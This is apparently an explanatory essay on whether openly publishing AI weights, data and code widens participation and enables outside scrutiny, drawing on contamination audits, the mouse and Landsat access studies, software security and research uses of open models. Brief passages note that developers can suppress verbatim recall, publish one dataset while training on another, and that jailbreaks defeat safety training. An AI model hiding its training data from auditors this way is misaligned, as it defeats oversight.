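# Whether open publication of AI models and datasets widens participation and improves oversight

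## What can be published about an AI system, and what does each part let outsiders do?

Open publication of artificial intelligence (AI) means putting parts of an AI system on the internet for anyone to download. Some companies publish a finished model but say little about how they made it. A few research groups also publish the text they trained their model on and the code used to train it. The companies with the most capable systems mostly keep them closed, and people use those systems through a website, an app or an API, a programming interface for sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs.

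Open publication of AI models and datasets grew out of open-source software, and its supporters expect similar benefits, with more people able to take part and more people looking for faults. Critics answer that people who mean harm can also use a published model, that its developer cannot take it back, and that participation widens less than supporters claim. A developer can publish many different parts of an AI system, called artefacts, and what outsiders can do depends heavily on which ones they get, though both sides often talk about "open AI" as if it were one thing.

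### The parts of an AI system

The core of a current AI system is a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program feeds the model examples, mostly text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the examples slightly better. Developers of language models now usually train in three stages. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them pre-training, mid-training and post-training. Pre-training uses a mass of web pages, code and academic papers. Mid-training uses a more selective mix, such as curated mathematics problems. Post-training uses example answers, human or machine preferences between answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Anyone who has the resulting weights and a program to run them can use the model, and can also change it by fine-tuning,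 which is further training on new data.

The training data are the examples the model learns from. The training code, including its settings, is the software that filters those examples and runs the training. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and they let a researcher see at what stage a model developed an ability or an unwanted behaviour. Documentation describes where the data came from, how the developer tested the model and what the model does badly, but a reader who has only the documentation cannot check it. Developers can also publish evaluations, which are the tests and their results.

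A licence sets the terms on which people may use the published material. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, modify and sell the material, from companies' own licences, which add conditions. Courts have yet to test many of those conditions.

### What each level of access lets an outsider check

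Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, described release in 2023 as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) builds on that idea. One practical question, whether a model's training data included a given test, shows what changes along this gradient. Developers advertise their models by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) defines this overlap as benchmark contamination and notes that near-copies of the questions can also cause it.

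When a developer keeps a model entirely in-house, outsiders can read whatever the developer chooses to write about it and can check nothing.

Chat or API access lets outsiders run experiments. To check for contamination, they can reword the test questions and see whether the score drops, or type in half a question and see whether the model supplies the other half word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence of contamination, but failure to produce one is weak evidence either way, because developers can train a model not to recite. The Swiss team behind the Apertus models did this deliberately. Xu, Turki and colleagues report in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (2026) that training for the first version suppressed verbatim memorisation. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) calls the contamination problem hardest for closed models, whose developers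 do not disclose their data. API experiments also depend on the model remaining available. *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline in 2026. Nobody could have repeated an experiment on those models while they were offline.

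In a gated download, the developer gives files to people who accept its conditions. Some gates screen applicants, while others barely restrict access. The gate for Apertus 1.5 records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the team send out updates. A gate affects who gets the files, but what those people can check depends on which files the developer provides. Developers can also use structured access, which gives selected outsiders deeper access on set conditions without any public release.

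An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Users can keep one version permanently, run it unobserved, inspect its internal computations and fine-tune it. They can also see the exact probability the model assigns to every word of a text. These probabilities matter for the contamination question because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to other text. Membership inference methods use this difference to estimate whether a text was in the training data.

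Methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text work rather badly. Shi and colleagues tested 18 of them on models whose training data were public, so the right answers were known, and matched the seen and unseen texts in quality, date and vocabulary. Given one text of each kind, the best methods identified the seen one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Curated mathematics was much easier to detect than other material. On pre-training text, the simplest of the leading methods was right only 59 percent of the time. Without the matching, results moved by up to 42 percentage points, a sign that the methods respond to differences between texts that are unrelated to training. Most of these methods use the model's output probabilities and ignore its internals, so someone with the weights may eventually do better.

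A benchmark has many questions, though, and weak signals add up. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how far. Let *m* be the number of questions tested, and let *e* be the gap between a detector's average score on seen and on unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. For an audit that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and catches real contamination 80 percent of the time, the smallest detectable share of leaked questions is roughly

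2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

With 400 questions and a gap of half a standard deviation, that comes to about 25 percent. If the developer had trained on 60 of the 400, the audit would miss it more often than not. The formula is only a rough guide, since it misjudged the number of questions needed in all nine settings where the researchers tried it directly. Still, "no evidence of contamination" can mean that the test was too weak to find any. Shihab and colleagues also cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit verdicts were correct.

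A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation, so outsiders can search the training data instead of inferring what it contains. To check that their "unseen" texts were not in the training data, Shi and colleagues split each text into overlapping runs of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), looked up every run in an index of the complete training data, and discarded any text with at least a fifth of its runs in the index. This settles the matter for literal copies, but researchers still have to judge whether a paraphrase or translation counts as the same question. A developer could also, in principle, publish one dataset and train on another. Training code and checkpoints help outsiders check for this, because a sceptic with enough computing power can rerun part of the training and compare the results.

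### Why "open-weight" and "open source" differ

"Open source" has a settled meaning for ordinary software. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the definition, which at its core requires that anyone may read, change and share the source code. An AI model has no exact equivalent of source code. Code and data together produce its weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program.

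In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, a system must give people the freedom to use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must also supply what people need to exercise these freedoms: the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release usually doesn't meet the code and data requirements, and a licence that forbids particular uses doesn't meet the requirement to allow use for any purpose. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

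Critics object that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires information about training data but not always the data itself. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the initiative's page of answers to common questions, sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they may legally pass on. For data that others can view online or obtain elsewhere, perhaps for a fee, they must say where to get it. They need only describe in detail data that they cannot share, such as medical records. FOSS Force (2025), a news site on free software, lists the lack of a requirement for open training data as its first objection to the definition. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need its original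 data.

That reply is persuasive about modification but much less so about checking. A model could meet the definition even if a benchmark were in the part of its training data that the developer describes but does not publish. Outsiders then could not settle whether the model had been trained on the test. "Fully open" is a more demanding standard when it means publishing the data themselves. Two years on, the definition is still at version 1.0, and the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes the first of a series of meetings about its future.

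### Who publishes what in late 2026

Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. The largest is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights. American companies tend to publish a model below their best. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-weight model in October, while the company keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 and sells access to its stronger GPT models. Lambert lists the terms of the main families as they stood in October 2026:

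| Developer | Open-weight model | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Own licence; separate agreement for companies earning over $20 million from running the model for others |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Own licence; security review for companies above $10 billion |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Own licence; $20 million threshold like Kimi K3's, plus limits on use |
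| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 |

Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since much but not all of their training data is public. The fully open projects are fewer and smaller. The best known is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in the United States. Of the open models that Shi and colleagues considered for their benchmark, only Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 offered complete data for all three stages of training. In 2026, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.5, which comes with its data, code, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project are also fully open.

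The most capable models, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, remain closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind them. Fully open models are further behind, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge of their own field. This makes it harder to draw general conclusions about AI from the models that are easiest to study. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Findings about Apertus may well apply to Kimi K3, but outsiders cannot check many of them without Kimi K3's training data.

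### Available is not the same as usable

People who are free to download a file may still be unable to use it. Solaiman and colleagues therefore separate availability (whether a developer has released a component) from access (whether people can use it). They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (the skill a person needs and the tools that reduce it) and utility (whether the component serves the person's purpose, for instance in their language).

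By their figures, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in compressed form in early 2025 took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of chips. Hardware has since become less of a barrier for some large models. Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Kimi K3 would not fit on them because it takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. People without such machines can rent them or pay a hosting company per use, and small models run on an ordinary personal computer.

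Retraining a model costs far more than searching its training data. The Apertus team used a national supercomputer to train its first models on 15 trillion tokens. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that the analogy with open-source software fails here, because publishing the code and know-how for a capable model does not give others the means to reproduce it. Anyone can search the data in a fully open release, but only a handful of well-equipped institutions can retrain the model.

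### Participation, scrutiny and oversight

Arguments for publication tend to treat several benefits as one, though publication can bring some without the others. Participation can mean using AI, building or studying it, or having a say in decisions about it. A programmer who builds a product on Alibaba's Qwen models is using AI, and perhaps building or studying it, but gains no influence over what Alibaba does next.

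Scrutiny is the examination of an artefact by people independent of its developer. Oversight is scrutiny combined with the power to get a fault corrected or a decision changed. Suppose a researcher searches Olmo's training data, which is possible because Ai2 published it, and finds a popular benchmark there. This scrutiny becomes oversight only if the researcher, or someone who acts on the finding, can get the inflated score withdrawn or the next model trained on cleaner data. Ai2 might do so willingly, but publishing the data does not oblige it to. Conversely, a regulator with the legal power to inspect a closed developer's training data and order changes would have oversight even if the public had never been able to download the model.

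## Why would publication widen participation and improve oversight?

The case for publication is that when developers put files online, somebody eventually corrects the faults. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), an essay from Ai2, the institute behind the fully open Olmo models, makes most of this case. It argues that universities, non-profits and small laboratories cannot build such models from scratch, so without published ones, fewer of them could do research on AI and a few companies would set more of the field's direction. Ai2 also wants independent researchers to examine the evidence for developers' claims, so that the public need not rely on the developers' word.

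At its strongest the argument has five steps, and each depends on a condition that may fail.

1. Publication makes access cheaper. This matters only if cost or the developer's permission was what kept people out. If they lacked hardware or skill, a free download changes little.
2. People whom the developer would not have chosen start to use and study the model. They have to hear about it and have a reason to spend their time on it.
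3. The newcomers look for different things. A hospital pharmacist may try questions that no tester at an AI company would think of. A thousand graduates of the same few computer science departments may not.
4. They publish what they find. That takes time and some reward for the effort, and also legal safety if the developer objects.
5. Someone with power over the model, or over its use, responds. That person has to learn of the finding, believe it and have a reason to act.

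Wider participation in using and studying AI requires only cheaper access and new entrants, but better oversight requires all five steps on the list. If each step had an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, all five would work about a third of the time.

Supporters can fairly reply that publication lets many people look for faults, and that only one of them needs to find each fault. Some of the benefit may come even if nobody inspects what is published. *Increased security through open source* (2008), which calls open source necessary for building more secure systems, argues that publishing code forces programmers to take more care over it and makes repairs easier and more likely. An AI developer who expects strangers to search the training data may likewise clean it first.

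Ai2 writes much less about the final response. Its examples are research projects that outsiders carried out with Olmo, such as one showing that paraphrased benchmark questions can make progress look greater than it is. It does not discuss who would have to act on the findings.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies that publish models often say they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues found in *Democratising AI* (2023) that AI companies and others use the phrase in four ways. Democratising use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Democratising development means helping more people design, build and study it. Democratising profits means spreading the money AI companies earn. Democratising governance means giving more people a say in how AI is used, developed, shared and regulated.

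Widening one kind of participation can leave the others unchanged. ChatGPT let a huge number of people use a language model, although OpenAI did not release the weights. Stability AI, whose motto was "AI by the people, for the people", let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. That widened both use and development, but people who downloaded the model got no share of the company's income and no vote in its decisions.

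Profits can be shared widely without releasing a model. Governments can tax them, and Seger and colleagues describe the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies would bind themselves to give away part of any enormous profits, for instance those above 1 percent of the world's economic output. The benefits of using a model can also spread without release. If a drug-discovery model is too dangerous to publish because it could also design poisons, a few licensed specialists could run it, and the resulting medicines could still reach everyone who needs them.

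Democratising governance sometimes conflicts with the other kinds of democratisation. If a citizens' assembly votes to keep a dangerous model closed, more people have had a say in the decision, but fewer can work on the model. Elizabeth Seger gave a similar example in an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. Asked whether progress on one kind of democratisation also advances the others, Seger answered, "I think kind of, maybe, sort of, not really." There are some links between them. People who have used ChatGPT can form better-informed opinions about regulating it, and more developers may mean more competition and less concentrated profits.

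Seger and colleagues treat outside evaluation of models as a benefit of democratising development, and note that it assumes more people examining a model will find more flaws. The argument for publication starts with gains in use and development and concludes that governance improves too, but downloading a model does not give anyone the authority to have its flaws corrected, which is a matter of governance.

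Even in development, wider participation usually takes more than making a model available to download. More than 1,000 volunteer developers around the world helped build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, over a year. Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French government funded the project. The volunteers might have come without a coordinator, but it is hard to believe they would have produced a working model together.

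### Does cheaper access bring in new people?

Two cases from outside AI provide a fairly good test. In each, access to a research tool suddenly became cheaper for reasons largely unrelated to any particular scientist's plans, and economists could compare the results with those for similar tools or places that the change affected less.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox switches off a gene in chosen tissues, and the Onco technique inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer. Academics using these mice had to sign a licence that required yearly reports to DuPont, limited the exchange of mice between colleagues and gave DuPont a claim on revenue from later products. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, negotiated an end to these terms for Cre-lox in 1998 and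 for Onco in 1999. Non-profit researchers could then get both kinds of mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, under a simple free licence. Nothing changed for mice made with a third technique, knock-out, because the University of Utah had never enforced its patent on it.

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) found the articles that first described each of 2,171 mice and counted their citations up to 2006. Researchers routinely cite the original article when they use a mouse, so citations are a rough record of use. The NIH agreements covered 130 of the mice. The economists compared the change in yearly citations for those 130 with the change for the rest, allowing for each article's age and usual level of citation.

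| Yearly citations | Change after the agreements, relative to other mice |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| By senior authors new to that mouse | +38% |
| By senior authors who had cited it before | +13%, not statistically significant |
| From institutions new to that mouse | +27% |
| From institutions that had cited it before | +13%, borderline significant |
| Keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
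| Keywords already in use | −7.5%, not statistically significant |

The rise in total citations was 22 percent in the first three years after a two-year transition and 43 percent after that, so the increase lasted. In the published version, which has the same title, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) also found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This matters because a standard defence of patents is that inventors will stop inventing if others can use their work too freely.

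The study counted an author as "new" if they had never before been the senior author of a paper citing that particular mouse, so newcomers could include established scientists, even a Nobel laureate at Harvard. The newcomers' advantage also shrinks under a stricter test that gives the DuPont mice their own time trend, as reported in *Économie de la science*, a lecture on the study (Aghion, 2016). In that test, citations by new authors initially rise by 12 percent and those by old authors by 3 percent, neither statistically significant, and both then grow by about 5 percent a year. The study is good evidence that easier access produced more research, but weaker evidence that newcomers did most of the extra work.

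The agreement affected the two techniques differently, which matters for AI licences. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain. Once researchers could get them, citations in basic-research journals rose by 120 percent, while those in applied journals did not change. Onco mice had been available from the Jackson Laboratory even before the agreement, but anyone who used them to develop a product risked a claim from DuPont. After the agreement removed that risk, citations in applied journals rose by 57 percent, while those in basic journals did not change. An open-weight model with a restrictive licence is roughly like the Onco mouse before 1999, because people can get it and experiment with it, but some will hesitate to build anything on it.

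The second case concerns Landsat, the US programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. From 1985 a private operator ran it, charged $4,400 per image and forbade buyers to share them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, collected about 24,000 publications that used or referred to Landsat up to 2005 and identified which places each publication covered.

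The study compares blocks of the Earth's surface, each about 115 miles on a side, that had many usable images by 1985 with blocks where bad weather and technical errors had left few. If limited access to images was holding research back, cheaper images should have helped most where good ones were plentiful. Relative to poorly covered blocks, yearly publications about well-covered blocks rose by a factor of three and highly cited publications by a factor of six, from low averages of 0.15 and 0.0019 per block per year. The chance that a block appeared in any publication in a given year rose by about half.

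Landsat also provides the best evidence that newcomers study different things. Nagaraj and colleagues counted a team as newcomers if none of its members had published with Landsat during the commercial period. These teams were the first to study 3,982 places, against 1,965 for teams with an established user, and each of their papers was 15 percent more likely to cover a new place. They also tended to work closer to home. The places outside the United States that they were first to study were on average 3,196 kilometres from them and 5,799 kilometres from established users. Chinese researchers, for example, used the images to track a freshwater snail that spreads schistosomiasis in Sichuan, which Western scientists might well never have thought to do.

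Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that these findings about variety don't show that cheaper images caused the changes after 1995. Science was growing fast in China and elsewhere anyway. The categories are also generous, since the "lower-ranked" universities stood between 50th and 200th in the world. In the comparison by national income, a paper with authors from several countries counted towards the poorest of them, even if a laboratory in a rich country had led the work.

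Landsat images became entirely free in 2008, and their use has since grown exponentially, according to *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*. But cost was not the only barrier. *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles for deploying PM2.5*, a 2026 report on a workshop about air-pollution sensors, reports that most participants did not combine satellite data with their own readings because they said they lacked technical knowledge or computing capacity. Scientists in wealthy countries still do most of the research that combines the two, even when it is about poorer countries. Radiant Earth's *Democratizing Open Machine Learning Technologies for Earth Observation* (2022) acknowledges that Earth science has gained tremendously from open access but disputes the common belief that opening data is the same as democratising them.

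### What carries over from mice and satellites to AI

Both cases are evidence that removing a barrier of cost or permission leads to more research, and Landsat is also evidence that new users study new subjects. I would expect both effects in AI wherever the price or the licence is the real obstacle.

Both cases differ greatly from fully open publication, though. The NIH agreements gave non-profit researchers a licence through a single supplier, and Landsat images still cost $2,500 each after 1995. The cases are evidence for cheap access on simple terms, which a developer could in principle also offer through structured access.

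Most of the people who took up the mice and the images already had laboratories, salaries and training, and lacked one input. Someone who downloads a large open-weight model may lack nearly everything else that research requires. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, considers it unclear how far such shortages limit the benefits of open models for research. A laboratory that rejected DuPont's terms could spend 18 months engineering its own mouse, whereas a researcher without a model's weights can often buy API access for very little. Publication should therefore add least for people who only want to use a model, and most for those whose questions require the weights or the training data.

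Finally, the economists counted papers about diseases, forests and cities. They did not measure whether outsiders caught mistakes by DuPont or Landsat's operators, or whether anyone corrected those mistakes. Open-source software offers better evidence on finding faults.

### Do more inspectors find more faults?

The best-known slogan of open-source software is that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow. The programmer Eric Raymond coined it in the late 1990s and called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system.

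A little arithmetic shows why the idea is attractive. Let *p* be the chance that one inspector finds a particular flaw, and let *n* be the number of inspectors, all working independently. The chance that every one of them misses it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each inspector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw, a hundred inspectors together have a 9.5 percent chance of finding it, a thousand have a 63 percent chance, and three thousand have a 95 percent chance. No company employs three thousand people to examine one model for one kind of flaw, but a popular open model may have millions of downloads.

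The formula should count independent inspectors rather than downloads. If a thousand people download a model but only ten examine it, the chance of finding the flaw is 1 percent. The chance is also 1 percent if all thousand examine it but fall into ten groups, with everyone in a group running the same tests on the same parts of the model, because each group adds no more than a single inspector would.

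A milder overlap also lowers the chance that a flaw is found. Suppose half of all flaws lie where these inspectors tend to look, and each inspector has a 0.2 percent chance of finding any given one of those. The other half lie where nobody looks. Averaged over all flaws, each inspector's chance is still one in a thousand, but a thousand inspectors now find a given flaw only 43 percent of the time, and adding more inspectors cannot raise that above 50 percent.

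The same formula shows how much newcomers could add. If a hundred people know a subject or language that the existing inspectors do not, and each has a 1 percent chance of noticing a flaw there, together they have a 63 percent chance of finding it, the same as a thousand of the original inspectors. The case for publication therefore depends at least as much on the variety of people it attracts as on their number, and examples like the Landsat snail support it better than download counts do.

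### When openness helps attackers equally

Someone who finds a flaw may want to exploit it. In 2002, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under certain ideal conditions, publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. He later explained the reasoning and its limits in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

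Testers of a large program find the easy bugs first. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the remaining bugs cause failures at a rate of about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. If withholding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find, *t* hours of testing achieve only what *t*/λ hours would with the source code. More bugs remain, and somebody with the source code would find them at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But attackers do not have the source code either, so they work λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to *K*/*t*.

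If λ = 5, *K* = 1 and each program gets 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug in the open program. In the closed program, the same testing is only as effective as 2,000 hours of open testing, so an attacker with the source code would need about 2,000 hours. Without the code, the attacker needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

The theorem assumes many independent bugs, which people find at random and programmers fix at once. Anderson used it to direct attention to whatever upsets the balance in practice, not to argue that openness makes no difference. Programmers may write better code when they know strangers will read it, which favours openness. But volunteers tend to fix what annoys them and neglect dull components, which a hostile government can pay people to study. Anderson argued that a component's security depends on how much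 scrutiny it actually gets rather than how much it could get.

Software with a very large number of rare bugs favours attackers, whether the code is open or closed. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one bug, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding that same bug.

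How far this applies to AI depends on the fault. Anderson's symmetry between attackers and defenders fits a trick that makes a model ignore its safety training, since whoever finds the trick can use it. It fits much less well when the fault is an inflated benchmark score or poor advice to speakers of a minority language. Attackers gain little from finding such faults, so extra inspectors mostly help the people who want the faults corrected. Inspectors mostly have to find a model's faults by experiment, because nobody can read weights like source code.

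### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

In April 2014 a Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently reported a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source software that many of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, was a missing check on the length of a message. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code had been public for two years and millions of people depended on it, but very few had inspected it. OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies began to pay for its upkeep only after the flaw was disclosed.

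The xz case of 2024 is more troubling, because the attacker exploited open participation. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing helpful work to xz Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. The overstretched volunteer who ran the project came to trust Jia Tan and shared control of it. Jia Tan then added a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take over affected machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it about five weeks after the first infected version came out, before it reached most of the systems at risk. Freund found it by accident, while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long.

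Access to the source code helped Freund trace the delay and let others confirm the finding within hours, which supports the case for openness. But the detection depended on luck. The attacker had also put the script that activated the backdoor only in the packaged release, so somebody who read every line in the public code repository would have missed it. Publishing an artefact helps inspectors only if people use that same artefact, and an AI developer who published one dataset and trained on another would create the same problem.

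### From finding to response

Organisations sometimes try to stop people from publishing what they have found. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting cash machine flaws that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The attempt backfired, as the three published their findings in a technical report just before the hearing and readers downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

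A slow response is a more common failure. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe software which found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. One supplier that Anderson's team warned in advance spent the whole grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Users can be as slow as suppliers. In O'Reilly's book chapter *Open Source and Security*, a programmer describes agonising over when to announce a flaw. The programmer called the effort "a complete waste of time" after half the world ignored the announcement and a worm spread through unprotected machines.

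Software is nevertheless a favourable case. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that announcing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. They contrast this with a method a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that people could misuse, and they expected openness to bring smaller security benefits in AI than in software.

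Their questions about repairs also apply to other faults in open models. Developers can rarely remove an unwanted behavior from a model as cleanly as a programmer adds a missing length check, and they cannot update copies already downloaded. Each user has to hear about the corrected version and choose to install it.

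## What can outside researchers do with open models, and which researchers do it?

Several recent studies have measured how scientists use AI models in published papers. They give good evidence that people can do things with weights that they cannot do through an API. They also show that researchers in the United States and China do most of this work, usually on models far smaller than the ones the public uses. It is much less clear how much of the research would have happened if developers had kept their models closed.

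### What researchers do with the weights

For the CSET study *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles chose eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. They read the most-cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of these families in the title or abstract, and found 258 (242 without duplicates) whose research needed the weights. For comparison, they collected 137 papers that used closed models. They sorted the ways researchers had used the models into eight categories.

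| Use | What it involves | Needs weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further for a particular task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Studying the model's internal computations | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinking the model so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Other modification | For example, changing the model to handle longer texts | Yes | 16% |
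| Continued pre-training | Adding general knowledge from a large body of text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models, or joining a language model to an image model | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware testing | Measuring how models run on particular devices | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Sending inputs and studying the outputs | No | Not counted |

The papers on closed models were much more uniform. All 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model. The other eight came from a separate search for papers that had fine-tuned a closed OpenAI model through the API. As of June 2025, that API let customers upload up to 512 megabytes of training data and adjust three settings, but they could not see what changed inside the model. OpenAI had halved the data limit during the study, which illustrates the risk of planning several years of research around an API.

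In 2021, researchers at Stanford used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way of adapting a model to a task without changing most of its weights. Their paper has since been cited more than 4,000 times. A team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry, and one beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Researchers in Singapore identified the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that matter most for refusing harmful requests, then edited them to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

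Most of this work is participation in building AI. Examination is the closest to scrutiny and appears in about a quarter of the papers, although researchers also fine-tune and modify models to find their flaws.

The table does not show how common these uses are in research generally. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so by design every paper in the open sample needed weights. They also missed papers that used a model without naming it in the title or abstract. The sample is good evidence of what researchers can do with weights, but not of how much research happens because weights are available. None of the eight model families came with its training data, so the study cannot show the extra value of a fully open model.

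### Which conclusions need weights, and which need training data

A researcher may be able to run an experiment on a closed model but not draw the conclusion they want from it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons.

A developer can update a closed model without changing its name, and may not announce the update. On one test of whether a model could recognise prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions.

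A closed product also contains more than a language model. The developer may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and outsiders usually cannot tell which component produced a result. If one product does better at arithmetic than another, it may have a better model or just a calculator.

Finally, many experiments need the probabilities a model assigns to possible words, while closed products mostly return only text. Some APIs provide probabilities for the few most likely words, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that provides them for words the researcher chooses.

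A test borrowed from psychology shows what researchers miss when they can see only a model's answers and not its probabilities. The test checks whether a language model's predictions fit the physical world. In one example, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with something to make one. "Leaves" would be unusual but would work, while "water" would not. Suppose that model A gives "leaves" a probability of 1 in 100,000 and "water" 1 in 10 million, and that model B reverses the two. Both models give "clothes" a much higher probability than either, so anyone who asks them to finish the sentence will almost always get "clothes" from both and will see no difference between them.

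A researcher who has the weights can run the sentence through the model and read off both probabilities. Without them, a researcher could request many completions and count the rare words. But model A would have to finish the sentence about a million times to produce "leaves" ten times, and the software that picks the words often discards very unlikely ones. Asking the model directly whether leaves or water would make a better pillow tests its ability to answer questions, which favours models with more fine-tuning.

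A researcher with only the weights cannot tell why model A prefers "leaves". Psychologists published this kind of test in 2000, so the training data may have included the sentence and the right answer. The researcher can check by searching the data, as with benchmark questions, and will need new sentences if this one is there. To find out whether the model learned about pillows from camping stories, the researcher would have to train a model without those stories, which also requires the training code and a lot of computing power.

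Michaelov and colleagues sort the aims of research by what each one requires:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce an answer that others can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model performs | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the other components are also known | Yes |
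| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the necessary probabilities are also available | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

They conclude that closed models, as companies now offer them, are unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or explains models. They make an exception for studies of how AI products affect people, since those should examine the products people use. This exception is fairly broad. If a researcher finds that a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, it hardly matters to patients whether the model or a hidden instruction caused it. The criticism applies much more strongly to papers that test a chatbot and then draw conclusions about language models in general.

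### What happens when developers retire a model

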